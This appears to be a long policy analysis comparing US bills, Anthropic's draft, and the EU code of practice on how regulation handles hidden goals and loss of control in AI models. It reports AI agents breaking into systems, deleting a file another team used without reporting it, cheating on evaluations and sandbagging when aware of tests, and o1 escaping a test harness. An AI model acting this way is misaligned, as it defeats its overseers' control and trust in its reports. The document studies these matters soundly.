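Anthropic then wrote a bill that was weaker than its proposal. On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic representatives had pitched to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's test for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, reach California's level of harm, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

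Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

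Such a procedure would be hardest to use against misalignment, even though the draft names it. Government lawyers could show a judge a successful attack in a hacking case, but in a case about hidden goals they would have to prove imminent danger with ambiguous test results and experts who disagreed. The model might act before they could prove it.

Evaluators would certify themselves instead of getting a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If researchers invented a good test for hidden goals, Congress would have to pass another law before the department could require it.

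One reason to involve a court is that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June without first proving its case to a judge. Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by letting the Secretary act first and then giving the developer a hearing, followed by a court review. The choice between the two approaches determines whether a model stays in use while people argue about the evidence, which matters most when the evidence is poor. Hashim also thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

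The October draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The draft would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting while offering less. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded, because lawmakers treat a bill that a company circulates as the company's request.

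### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Measure | Names misalignment? | Evidence that would matter | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No | Score on a classified cyber test | Signed June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as evading control, loss of control and deception | Capability tests, a verifier's judgement and, for suspension, a finding of imminent risk | Pending in Congress in October 2026 |
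| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, as scheming and loss of control | Federal test results, with no pass mark | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, as pursuit of an unintended goal | An incident that has already happened | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's June framework | Yes, as loss of control | A finding of significant risk, or an inadequate evaluation | Published as a proposal |
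| Anthropic's October draft | Yes, as escape from control | Proof of imminent risk in court | Anthropic promised a partial rewrite |

None of the three bills in Congress appears to have become law by early December 2026. Lieu said in an August interview, republished by his office, that the Kill Switch Act needed to pass "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

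## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union already has rules in force that cover loss of control. Most leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that requires them to assess this risk for every model the rules cover, even one with modest test scores. The code also lists "misalignment with human intent" as a possible source of risk. It is the strongest counterexample to the claim that regulation ignores misalignment. But a company can follow the code and release a model without confirming what goals the model has.

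### From the AI Act to the code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act defines this as "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models and that has a significant impact on the EU market. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The law therefore defines systemic risk in terms of capability and mentions alignment only vaguely.

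Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), sets out ten commitments. A company can use them to show that it meets Article 55, the part of the Act on systemic risk, although following them is not conclusive proof.

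*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign, and TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the list. The code is voluntary, but companies that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

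### Loss of control as a risk of its own

The code requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This risk may arise from misalignment, deception or power-seeking, among other things.

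California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave the term undefined. Under the European definition, a model that resisted correction could pose the risk even if it had hurt nobody and never left its developer's servers.

The code also separately lists propensities, which it describes as a model's "inclinations or tendencies". The first two are misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. Later entries include a model's resistance to having its goals changed, "colluding" with other AI models, and lawlessness, which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fit the last two fairly well, since they shared methods with one another and attacked systems they had no right to enter.

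### One risk, step by step

Suppose a company is preparing a model that will write and run software for its customers and staff. The table shows what the code requires the company to do about loss of control.

| Step | The company's duty | Place of propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Include the risk and write scenarios for it | Possible sources of the risk |
| Evaluation | Run state-of-the-art tests and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Among the things the tests may assess |
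| Acceptance | Set measurable tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable | Optional |
| Mitigation | Add safeguards, or hold the model back, until the risk is acceptable | Possible targets of safeguards |
| Reporting | Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules | Compulsory, but only as a high-level description |

The company cannot skip the first step by arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous. For example, it might write a scenario in which the model disables the software that monitors it. It would then test the model and estimate the risk, in numbers or with a word such as "moderate". Independent evaluators must normally run tests too.

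Capability becomes decisive when a company judges whether a risk is acceptable. The company must set risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", which "may additionally incorporate model propensities", meaning how the model tends to behave. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk outside the four on the compulsory list, the company can use other criteria. Loss of control is on that list, so a company must define its tiers for that risk by capability even if it thinks capability is a poor guide to it.

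If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suitable safeguards include filtering out training data that might teach a model to write misleading reasoning. The security rules also treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, like a disgruntled employee, and call for barriers that stop it from copying its own weights elsewhere.

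The company must give the AI Office its full Model Report by the time it releases the model, though the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days. After release, the company must report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning or having good reason to suspect that its model was involved. For its most capable models, it must normally update the Model Report at least every six months.

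### Evidence about what a model tends to do

The Model Report must describe the model's propensities and specify how the company intends the model to behave. An official can therefore compare the intended behaviour with the test results, which is roughly what verifying alignment would involve, but the quality of the specification and the tests limits how reliable the comparison is.

The company must also include all evaluation results relevant to the risk, with at least five random samples of what the model did in each evaluation. Random samples prevent a company from showing only flattering examples, but are unlikely to include rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, five samples have about a 0.05% chance of including such a run. The company must add any other run that materially affects its understanding of the risk, but it can only add runs it has noticed. The AI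 Office can ask for more samples.

The code does not specify how much evidence a company needs about propensities. It calls for evaluations of "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances include a model's access to tools. A company could read "and/or" as allowing it to test only capabilities. That reading is hard to reconcile with the duty to describe propensities in the report, but a high-level description could still be based on very few tests.

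Another weakness is that companies can skip independent evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, such a model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference in propensities that would materially increase the risk. The exemption is sensible for a small or slightly altered model, but a company would not know if the model had acquired a hidden goal. The exemption would not usually apply to a company's most capable new model, because that model would score higher.

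### Test awareness in the code

The code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", as well as other ways of undermining oversight. Companies must use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". They must also show that results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real use.

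These provisions work better for hidden abilities than for hidden goals. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. The code has no equivalent standard for drawing out misalignment. It does require testers to reproduce the tools and software the model will have in use, which would make a test more realistic, but the model might still recognise that it is being tested.

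Samwald and colleagues also foresaw that written reasoning might become less useful. Their examples of developments to report to the AI Office include a model whose chain of thought is "less legible by humans". More than a year later, OpenAI measured a related decline in GPT-6 Astra.

The "state of the art" standard also changes as the science advances. If researchers invented a reliable test for hidden goals, signatories would probably have to use it, even if the law stayed the same. Anthropic's October draft for the US Congress lacked this flexibility. For now, a company can meet the European standard by using the best available tests and still not know what goals its model has.

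### Releasing a model with unconfirmed goals

A company may tell the AI Office that it cannot confirm a model's goals and release the model anyway, as long as it judges the risk of losing control acceptable. It could argue that the model is incapable of causing a loss of control (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent one (a control argument), or both, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6.

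Uncertainty about a model's goals still affects the decision through the safety margin, an allowance for error that the company must apply when it judges the risk. In a hypothetical case, a company's tier begins where a model completes a forbidden side task unnoticed in 20% of attempts, and its new model succeeds in 12%. With a margin of 5 percentage points for ordinary measurement error, the company treats the result as 17%, below the tier. If it suspects that the model held back, it might use a margin of 10 points, which brings the result to 22% and places the model in the tier. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so two companies with the same test result could make opposite decisions.

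Under the code, a signatory must justify its decision in detail and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must update its Model Report if one of those conditions occurs. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 included such a list.

The code's preamble comes closest to treating a lack of evidence as a danger in itself. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, a description that fits hidden goals well. But it applies the principle only by saying that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. It does not tell them to wait until someone can assess the model's goals.

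### From the third draft to the final text

*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went out for comment in March of that year, with one more round of drafting to come. Its selected risks already included loss of control. In an online discussion, one critic objected that the draft listed misalignment as possibly relevant but didn't explain how companies should document or reduce particular misalignment risks. The critic also wanted the code to mention interpretability. Another participant replied that the code should focus on outcomes, and that interpretability methods were not yet good enough to make compulsory. Amodei took a similar view of compulsory interpretability scans in 2025.

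The final text partly answers the objection by requiring every Model Report to describe the model's propensities. It also gives evaluators access to a model's internal activations where appropriate, which allows interpretability work but doesn't require it. But propensities are still optional in the tiers used to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so the objection still applies to the most important decision.

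### What companies have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the code's four risks, and its tiers for loss of control are based mainly on capability, as the code requires. But the top tier also depends on whether monitoring still works, so a company that applied it strictly would treat its inability to check the model as a reason to act.

Signatories send their full Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence. They have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. If a company has admitted in a Model Report that it cannot confirm a model's goals, the public may never find out. Anthropic's published risk reports go well beyond the high-level summary that the code calls for.

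### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the office's evaluation unit. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Seth and Sankarapu think outsiders can only partly check claims made under that article.

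Officials have talked publicly about control, but mostly in terms of containment. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their advanced models under control" and said the Commission could restrict or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Office was asking companies about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, among other things (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On security, the office wanted to know whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Outside evaluations could produce evidence about a model's goals, but neither official specified what evidence would be enough.

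The first test of the rules concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption seems easier to defend for OpenAI's unreleased research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

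A broad exemption would also weaken the code. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but the AI Office might be unable to enforce that promise while a model is still in the laboratory. Developers often first see signs of misalignment at that stage. On December 6, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

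## Why the rules measure capabilities

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model that qualifies as a frontier model under every law. The developer announces that it cannot confirm what goals the model has. The model scores below every capability threshold and has caused no incidents. The table shows what each set of rules would require if the bills before Congress had passed.

| Rules | What the developer must do | What could hold the model back |
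|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Cover the model in its risk reports | The company's own decision |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nothing extra about misalignment | A High or Critical rating |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments | Only the promises in that framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Make similar disclosures | Only the promises in its framework |
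| Illinois's SB 315 | Make similar disclosures, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Only the promises in its framework |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework and a report on the model; the largest developers also need a verifier's judgement of the risk | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Take part in federal tests, including tests for scheming | Refusing to take part |
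| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut the model down | An incident |
| EU code of practice | Assess loss of control, describe the model's propensities and justify accepting the risk | A judgement, normally the company's own, that the risk is unacceptable |

The admission alone would not stop the release under any of these rules. The EU code comes closest, because the company would have to assess the risk of losing control of the model despite its low scores. The FRONTIER Act would bring in an outside reviewer, but only for the largest developers, and a critical review would not by itself block the release.

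A score above a hacking threshold would have more effect, because OpenAI and large developers in California would then have to apply the safeguards they promised in their frameworks.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" unless they made it reasonably and in good faith. A developer that had admitted doubts about a model's alignment would risk breaking this rule if it later advertised the model's goals as confirmed. That would be the admission's only legal effect in California, because the law requires nothing further from a developer that is candid about its doubts.

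### Ease of measurement

Testers can prove that a model can hack by having it hack something, but nobody has a reliable test for hidden goals. If this difference explains the rules, we would expect them to cover whatever testers can measure, including a model's tendencies, and leave out the rest.

The June executive order set a deadline for a classified cyber benchmark, which Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives as August 1, 2026. That deadline was plausible only because people already knew how to test a model's hacking ability, and nobody could have set a similar one for a test of hidden goals.

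But earlier regulators probably did not weigh one kind of measurement against another. Stanovsky and colleagues reviewed major initiatives up to January 2025 and found that they called for testing only in general terms. President Biden's executive order, for example, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" without defining them. Stanovsky and colleagues concluded that regulators seem unaware that researchers cannot explain why a deep-learning model behaves as it does, because none of the initiatives acknowledged this. That omission is weak evidence that regulators were unaware, and just six months later the EU code addressed models that recognise tests. Still, if regulators had not noticed that goals are hard to measure, they cannot have chosen to measure capabilities for that reason.

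Some propensities can also be measured. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the AI security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, began publishing its own safety tests of leading models. One benchmark, which Gray Swan lists under loss of control, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

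| Models | Average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to please them, but it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance. A legislature could require developers to publish such rates or set a maximum, similar to xAI's past promise to release only models that lied less than half the time on a benchmark.

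None of the laws or bills in the first table sets a maximum. The tracker is newer than all of them, but the lying benchmark that xAI used was available in August 2025, before California passed SB 53. The difficulty of measurement therefore explains why no law has a standard for hidden goals, but not why no law has one for cheating or lying.

Capability scores are a poor substitute for these measurements. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it checked for cheating in its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. Across developers, more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks that how a company trains a model matters a great deal, as well as the model's raw ability. A regulator who knew only that a model fell below a capability threshold would therefore know little about how often it cheats.

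### What a low cheating rate leaves open

A low score on such a test cannot establish that a model has no hidden goal, partly because the sample is small. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and ran each variant five times, or roughly 125 runs per model, so Astra's 0.8% represents about one run. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that misbehaved in one run out of 10,000 would have about a 99% chance of completing 125 runs without misbehaving.

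More runs would help with that, but they wouldn't solve the problem of a model recognising the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task, telling the model it was in a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if they hold up, a low score for Fable 5.2 may partly reflect the model treating the task as a test.

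Test results also depend on the choice of scenarios. On a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, while Gray Swan rated the two models equally.

A model's tendency to cheat can also depend on what the agents around it do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. Testing these models one at a time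 would have seriously underestimated how often they cheat in groups.

Finally, a model can cheat without having hidden goals. Suppose a bookkeeping model has to balance a ledger and inserts a false entry to close the gap. That shows the model cuts corners under pressure, but it shows almost nothing about whether the model would divert a large payment while the auditor was away. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying intent to deceive. When its researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules.

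High scores are more informative than low ones. They show directly that a model uses means its developers did not intend, which is one form of misalignment. They may also be a warning of more serious forms. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. A regulator could reasonably act on a score of 62.8%, but would have no reason to stop looking for misalignment after a score of 0.8%.

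### Harms and culprits

Law usually deals with a person who has harmed someone. If this focus explains the rules, we would expect their provisions to depend on an injury or a human offender, and not to cover a model's unknown goals, which involve neither.

Several provisions refer to injuries or crimes. California requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The June executive order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. SB 53 describes some of what an unsupervised model might do in terms of human crimes.

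Other provisions do not fit this explanation. Neither California's clause on a model that deceives its developer nor the FRONTIER Act's clause on loss of control requires an injury. The capability threshold fits least well, because companies and lawmakers treat a high score on a hacking test as a reason to act even though it involves no victim or culprit. The explanation therefore works better for rules about incidents than for rules about releases.

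Even in California, the injury requirement came at least partly from bargaining, and legal habit may not explain it. Legislators narrowed that part of the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Company frameworks as a template

Perhaps legislators copied what companies were already doing and took their advice on the rest. If so, the laws would have the same structure and gaps as the companies' safety frameworks, and late amendments would bring the laws closer to what developers wanted.

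SB 53 fits the first prediction almost perfectly. Its opening findings state that the major developers have already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", and that the problem is inconsistent reporting. The law requires large developers to write such a framework and lets them choose the thresholds. The findings treat loss of control as one of the dangers that could arise if AI systems "have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". Most company frameworks approach misalignment the same way.

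New York then took much of its wording from California, and the FRONTIER Act took most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu describe such a loop, in which lawmakers accept an easy form of evidence and the next law reuses it. They present it as a plausible expectation, not a proven cause.

The evidence about developers' advice is more mixed. The Assembly committee's analysis shows how much else SB 53's opponents won:

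- no independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- a maximum penalty of $1 million instead of $10 million
- no public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use internally
- a revenue threshold for large developers of $500 million instead of $100 million

These concessions weakened the law, but none replaced a rule about goals with a rule about capabilities. An earlier version of the bill already defined "dangerous capabilities", so the focus on capabilities came before the bargaining. Industry was also divided, with Anthropic supporting the bill and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposing it.

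Industry pressure also seems to have reduced what Trump asked of companies in the executive order. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". The postponement reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) likewise reports that several prominent executives had objected. There is no sign that the executives had provisions on misalignment removed from an earlier draft.

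Legislators' reliance on companies for information may shape the rules more than lobbying does. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warned that only a few self-interested private companies knew what risks their models posed, which left legislators dependent on industry experts. Such legislators would tend to write rules around the tests that companies already ran, which in 2025 were mostly tests of capability.

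The European code is the main counterexample, because it required companies to assess the risk of loss of control, which went further than most of their own frameworks. Its capability-based risk tiers resemble the ones in those frameworks, but the drafters could have taken that approach from the AI Act.

### Visible cyberattacks and security agencies

The companies' most alarming public demonstrations have involved hacking. If visible events drive regulation, the measures that followed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 should focus on cyberattacks and assign the work to security agencies.

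The June order does that. A one-page brief from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the danger as the ability to find unknown flaws, produce working exploits and run complex operations "with minimal human input". Besides the National Security Agency, the order gave tasks to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A month earlier, Google and Microsoft had agreed to let the government examine their models for national security purposes.

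The brief's wording suggests how narrow this approach is. A model that can run an attack with minimal human input could also run one that no human asked for, but the order covers only how well the model hacks.

Government institutions had already been moving towards security. Seth and Sankarapu note that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and that a new body called CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute later that year. They add that the theme of the international AI summits changed from "Safety" in 2023 to "Impact" in 2026. The new names do not necessarily mean that the work has changed, since the British institute still tests models for sabotage and cheating.

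This explanation cannot account for rules that predate Mythos Preview. The EU published its code in July 2025, and California passed SB 53 that September. Both include capability thresholds. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed compulsory tests for scheming that September, without any comparable public incident to prompt them.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test, because it was a cyberattack that no person had ordered. If visibility is what matters, the incident should lead to rules about models' behaviour. It added urgency to the AI Kill Switch Act and led the European AI Office to demand information from OpenAI. But officials have mostly asked about containment and monitoring, and only five months have passed.

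Misalignment may become visible mainly through hacking. AISI once ran a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Security staff noticed because the model targeted a computer system, and they would have received no alert if it had quietly given misleading advice instead.

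### Disagreement among officials

Officials may also disagree about whether misalignment is a serious risk. If so, they would probably compromise on laws that mention the danger but attach few consequences to it. Many of the rules fit this pattern. SB 53, for example, mentions models that evade control but lets developers decide what to do about them.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The executive order does not mention misalignment, but that might reflect either doubt about the danger or the order's subject. The division does not obviously follow party lines, since a Republican and a Democrat wrote the Senate bill on scheming. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 passed the state Senate by 37 votes to 0 and the Assembly's privacy committee by 10 to 0. Legislators who thought loss of control was a fantasy could have objected then, but a unanimous vote for a disclosure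 law does not show that they would have supported anything more burdensome.

Capabilities are easier to measure than hidden goals, which best explains why there is no standard for hidden goals. Even legislatures that wanted one have not found a way to write it. Copying best explains why so many rules have the same structure. The attention to cyberattacks explains the executive order and little else. Disagreement about the danger may well have limited all of the rules, but they would look much the same if officials had agreed about it and not known what to require.

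### Claims that nobody can check

Seth and Sankarapu think the rules already depend on claims about hidden goals, whereas all these explanations assume that the rules leave such goals out. They think governments now want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but accept behavioural tests and paperwork that cannot provide it. They cite a provision of the EU's AI Act under which human overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The Act does not specify how to check that an interpretation is correct.

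They examined 21 documents. Seventeen were laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, were a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, California's vetoed SB 1047 and the companies' own safety frameworks.

For each document, Seth and Sankarapu recorded the steps it sets out for developers, what would have to be true of a model for the result to mean anything, what evidence counts, and how much access to the model that evidence implies. The lowest level of access is asking the model questions. Higher levels add documentation, then some of the model's internal activity, then its weights and training data. The highest level belongs to state bodies with special legal powers. Seth and Sankarapu then compared the access each document implies with what outside evaluators such as METR and AISI routinely received under voluntary agreements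 in 2024 and 2025.

| Rating | Whether outsiders could check the claims | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Some claims now, others only in part | 1 (Singapore's AI Verify) |
| Amber | In part, or with better access | 16, including the EU code and the companies' frameworks |
| Red | No, because outsiders lack the necessary access | 3 (SB 53, SB 1047 and parts of the AI Act) |
| None | Not rated | 1 (the United Nations resolution) |

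Singapore did best because its testing toolkit mostly covers claims that testers can check from outside, such as whether a system treats groups of people differently. Seth and Sankarapu also tried changing the five most debatable amber ratings to green for claims of this kind. Even then, at least 17 of the 21 documents involved some claim that outsiders could not check.

The study has several weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect their own view of what evaluators ought to be able to do, and that they have no data to prove the gap is widening. They also make small mistakes, counting four red documents in the text but three in the table, and listing an Emirati strategy they date to 2017 among measures adopted since 2019.

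The paper's treatment of SB 53 is its most serious problem, because the law is one of its main examples and one of the four texts it checked. The paper states that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law allows fines of up to $1 million. The paper also rates SB 53 red and Article 55 of the AI Act amber, although it records the same kinds of accepted evidence for both. The ratings differ because the paper reads SB 53 as requiring claims that a model has no hidden objectives. The statute requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker demand.

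As the case at the start of this section shows, a developer can admit that it cannot confirm its model's goals without violating SB 53, because the law does not require a claim that the model has no hidden goals. The diagnosis fits the EU code better, because the code requires a company to decide that the risk of losing control is acceptable. It would also fit the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers would have to make a similar judgement. Both judgements depend partly on the model's goals, and the evidence may not support a conclusion.

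Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that regulators know nobody can prove that a model is aligned, and deliberately ask for a responsible process instead. They accept this for most kinds of risk but not for catastrophic ones. Whether they are right affects what lawmakers should do. A law that leaves out hidden goals needs a provision on them. If a law already rests on the assumption that models have none, lawmakers need either to require better evidence, such as the evidence from inside the model that Seth and Sankarapu recommend, or to claim less for the law.

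### Ordinary technology or a loss of control

Some people think lawmakers are right not to regulate a model's goals. They regard AI as an ordinary technology and think society should govern how people use it. *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion article in The Next Web, argues that even a perfectly aligned model could not show an auditor who used it, on what data or under whose rules. Those are facts about how an organisation set the model up.

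The article's solution comes from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which described a component that decides whether a computer may carry out an action. People can trust such a component if nobody can tamper with it, every action has to pass through it, and it is small enough to check completely. An AI model fails all of these conditions. For example, text in a document can change the behaviour of a model that reads it, and nobody can check billions of weights. The article therefore proposes putting the controls in a small, separate program.

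Suppose a bookkeeping model proposes to pay a supplier £4,000. The separate program checks whether the firm's rules allow the payment and whether the model has permission to make it, so the firm doesn't have to determine the model's goals. If both checks pass, another component sends the money. Otherwise, the payment stops there. A log records what happened in either case.

This argument supports rules about use more directly than rules about capability, and the article is skeptical of benchmark scores. But the argument can be extended to defend capability thresholds. A model can cause harm only through what it does, so a regulator needs to know how much damage it could do and whether the controls could prevent it. Capability tests help with both. A rule about a model's goals would either require evidence that nobody has, which would block every release, or accept weak evidence and create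 false confidence.

Stanford HAI's brief adds that rules that cannot be carried out can themselves do harm. A licensing system without clear standards might burden smaller companies, obstruct useful safety research and leave a few rich firms in control of the market. The brief favours reports of harmful incidents and government-supervised audits, which would show officials what is going wrong. It dates from 2023, when there was much less evidence of misaligned behaviour, but its warning about impossible standards would apply today to any rule requiring proof of a model's goals.

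The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI, sees the situation very differently. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues that current methods cannot make an AI safe if it is superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. It quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". The memo does not discuss the ordinary-technology view, but it implies an objection to it. Controls around a model work only while the model cannot defeat them, so nobody should rely on them when the model is better than its overseers at finding weaknesses.

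MIRI presents today's failures as early signs. When xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had tried to fix Grok by changing its instructions and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. MIRI also describes a hacking test in which a server that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test and used it to get the answer.

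These examples are strong evidence that developers cannot shape their models' behaviour precisely, but weaker evidence of hidden goals. Grok's outburst was public, and o1 was pursuing the goal its testers had set. Some of the memo's other examples are cases of misuse, such as people tricking models into ignoring their safeguards. Many of the examples also involve models from 2024 and 2025. The leading models of late 2026 rarely cheat on Gray Swan's tests, though this may be partly because they detect that they are being tested.

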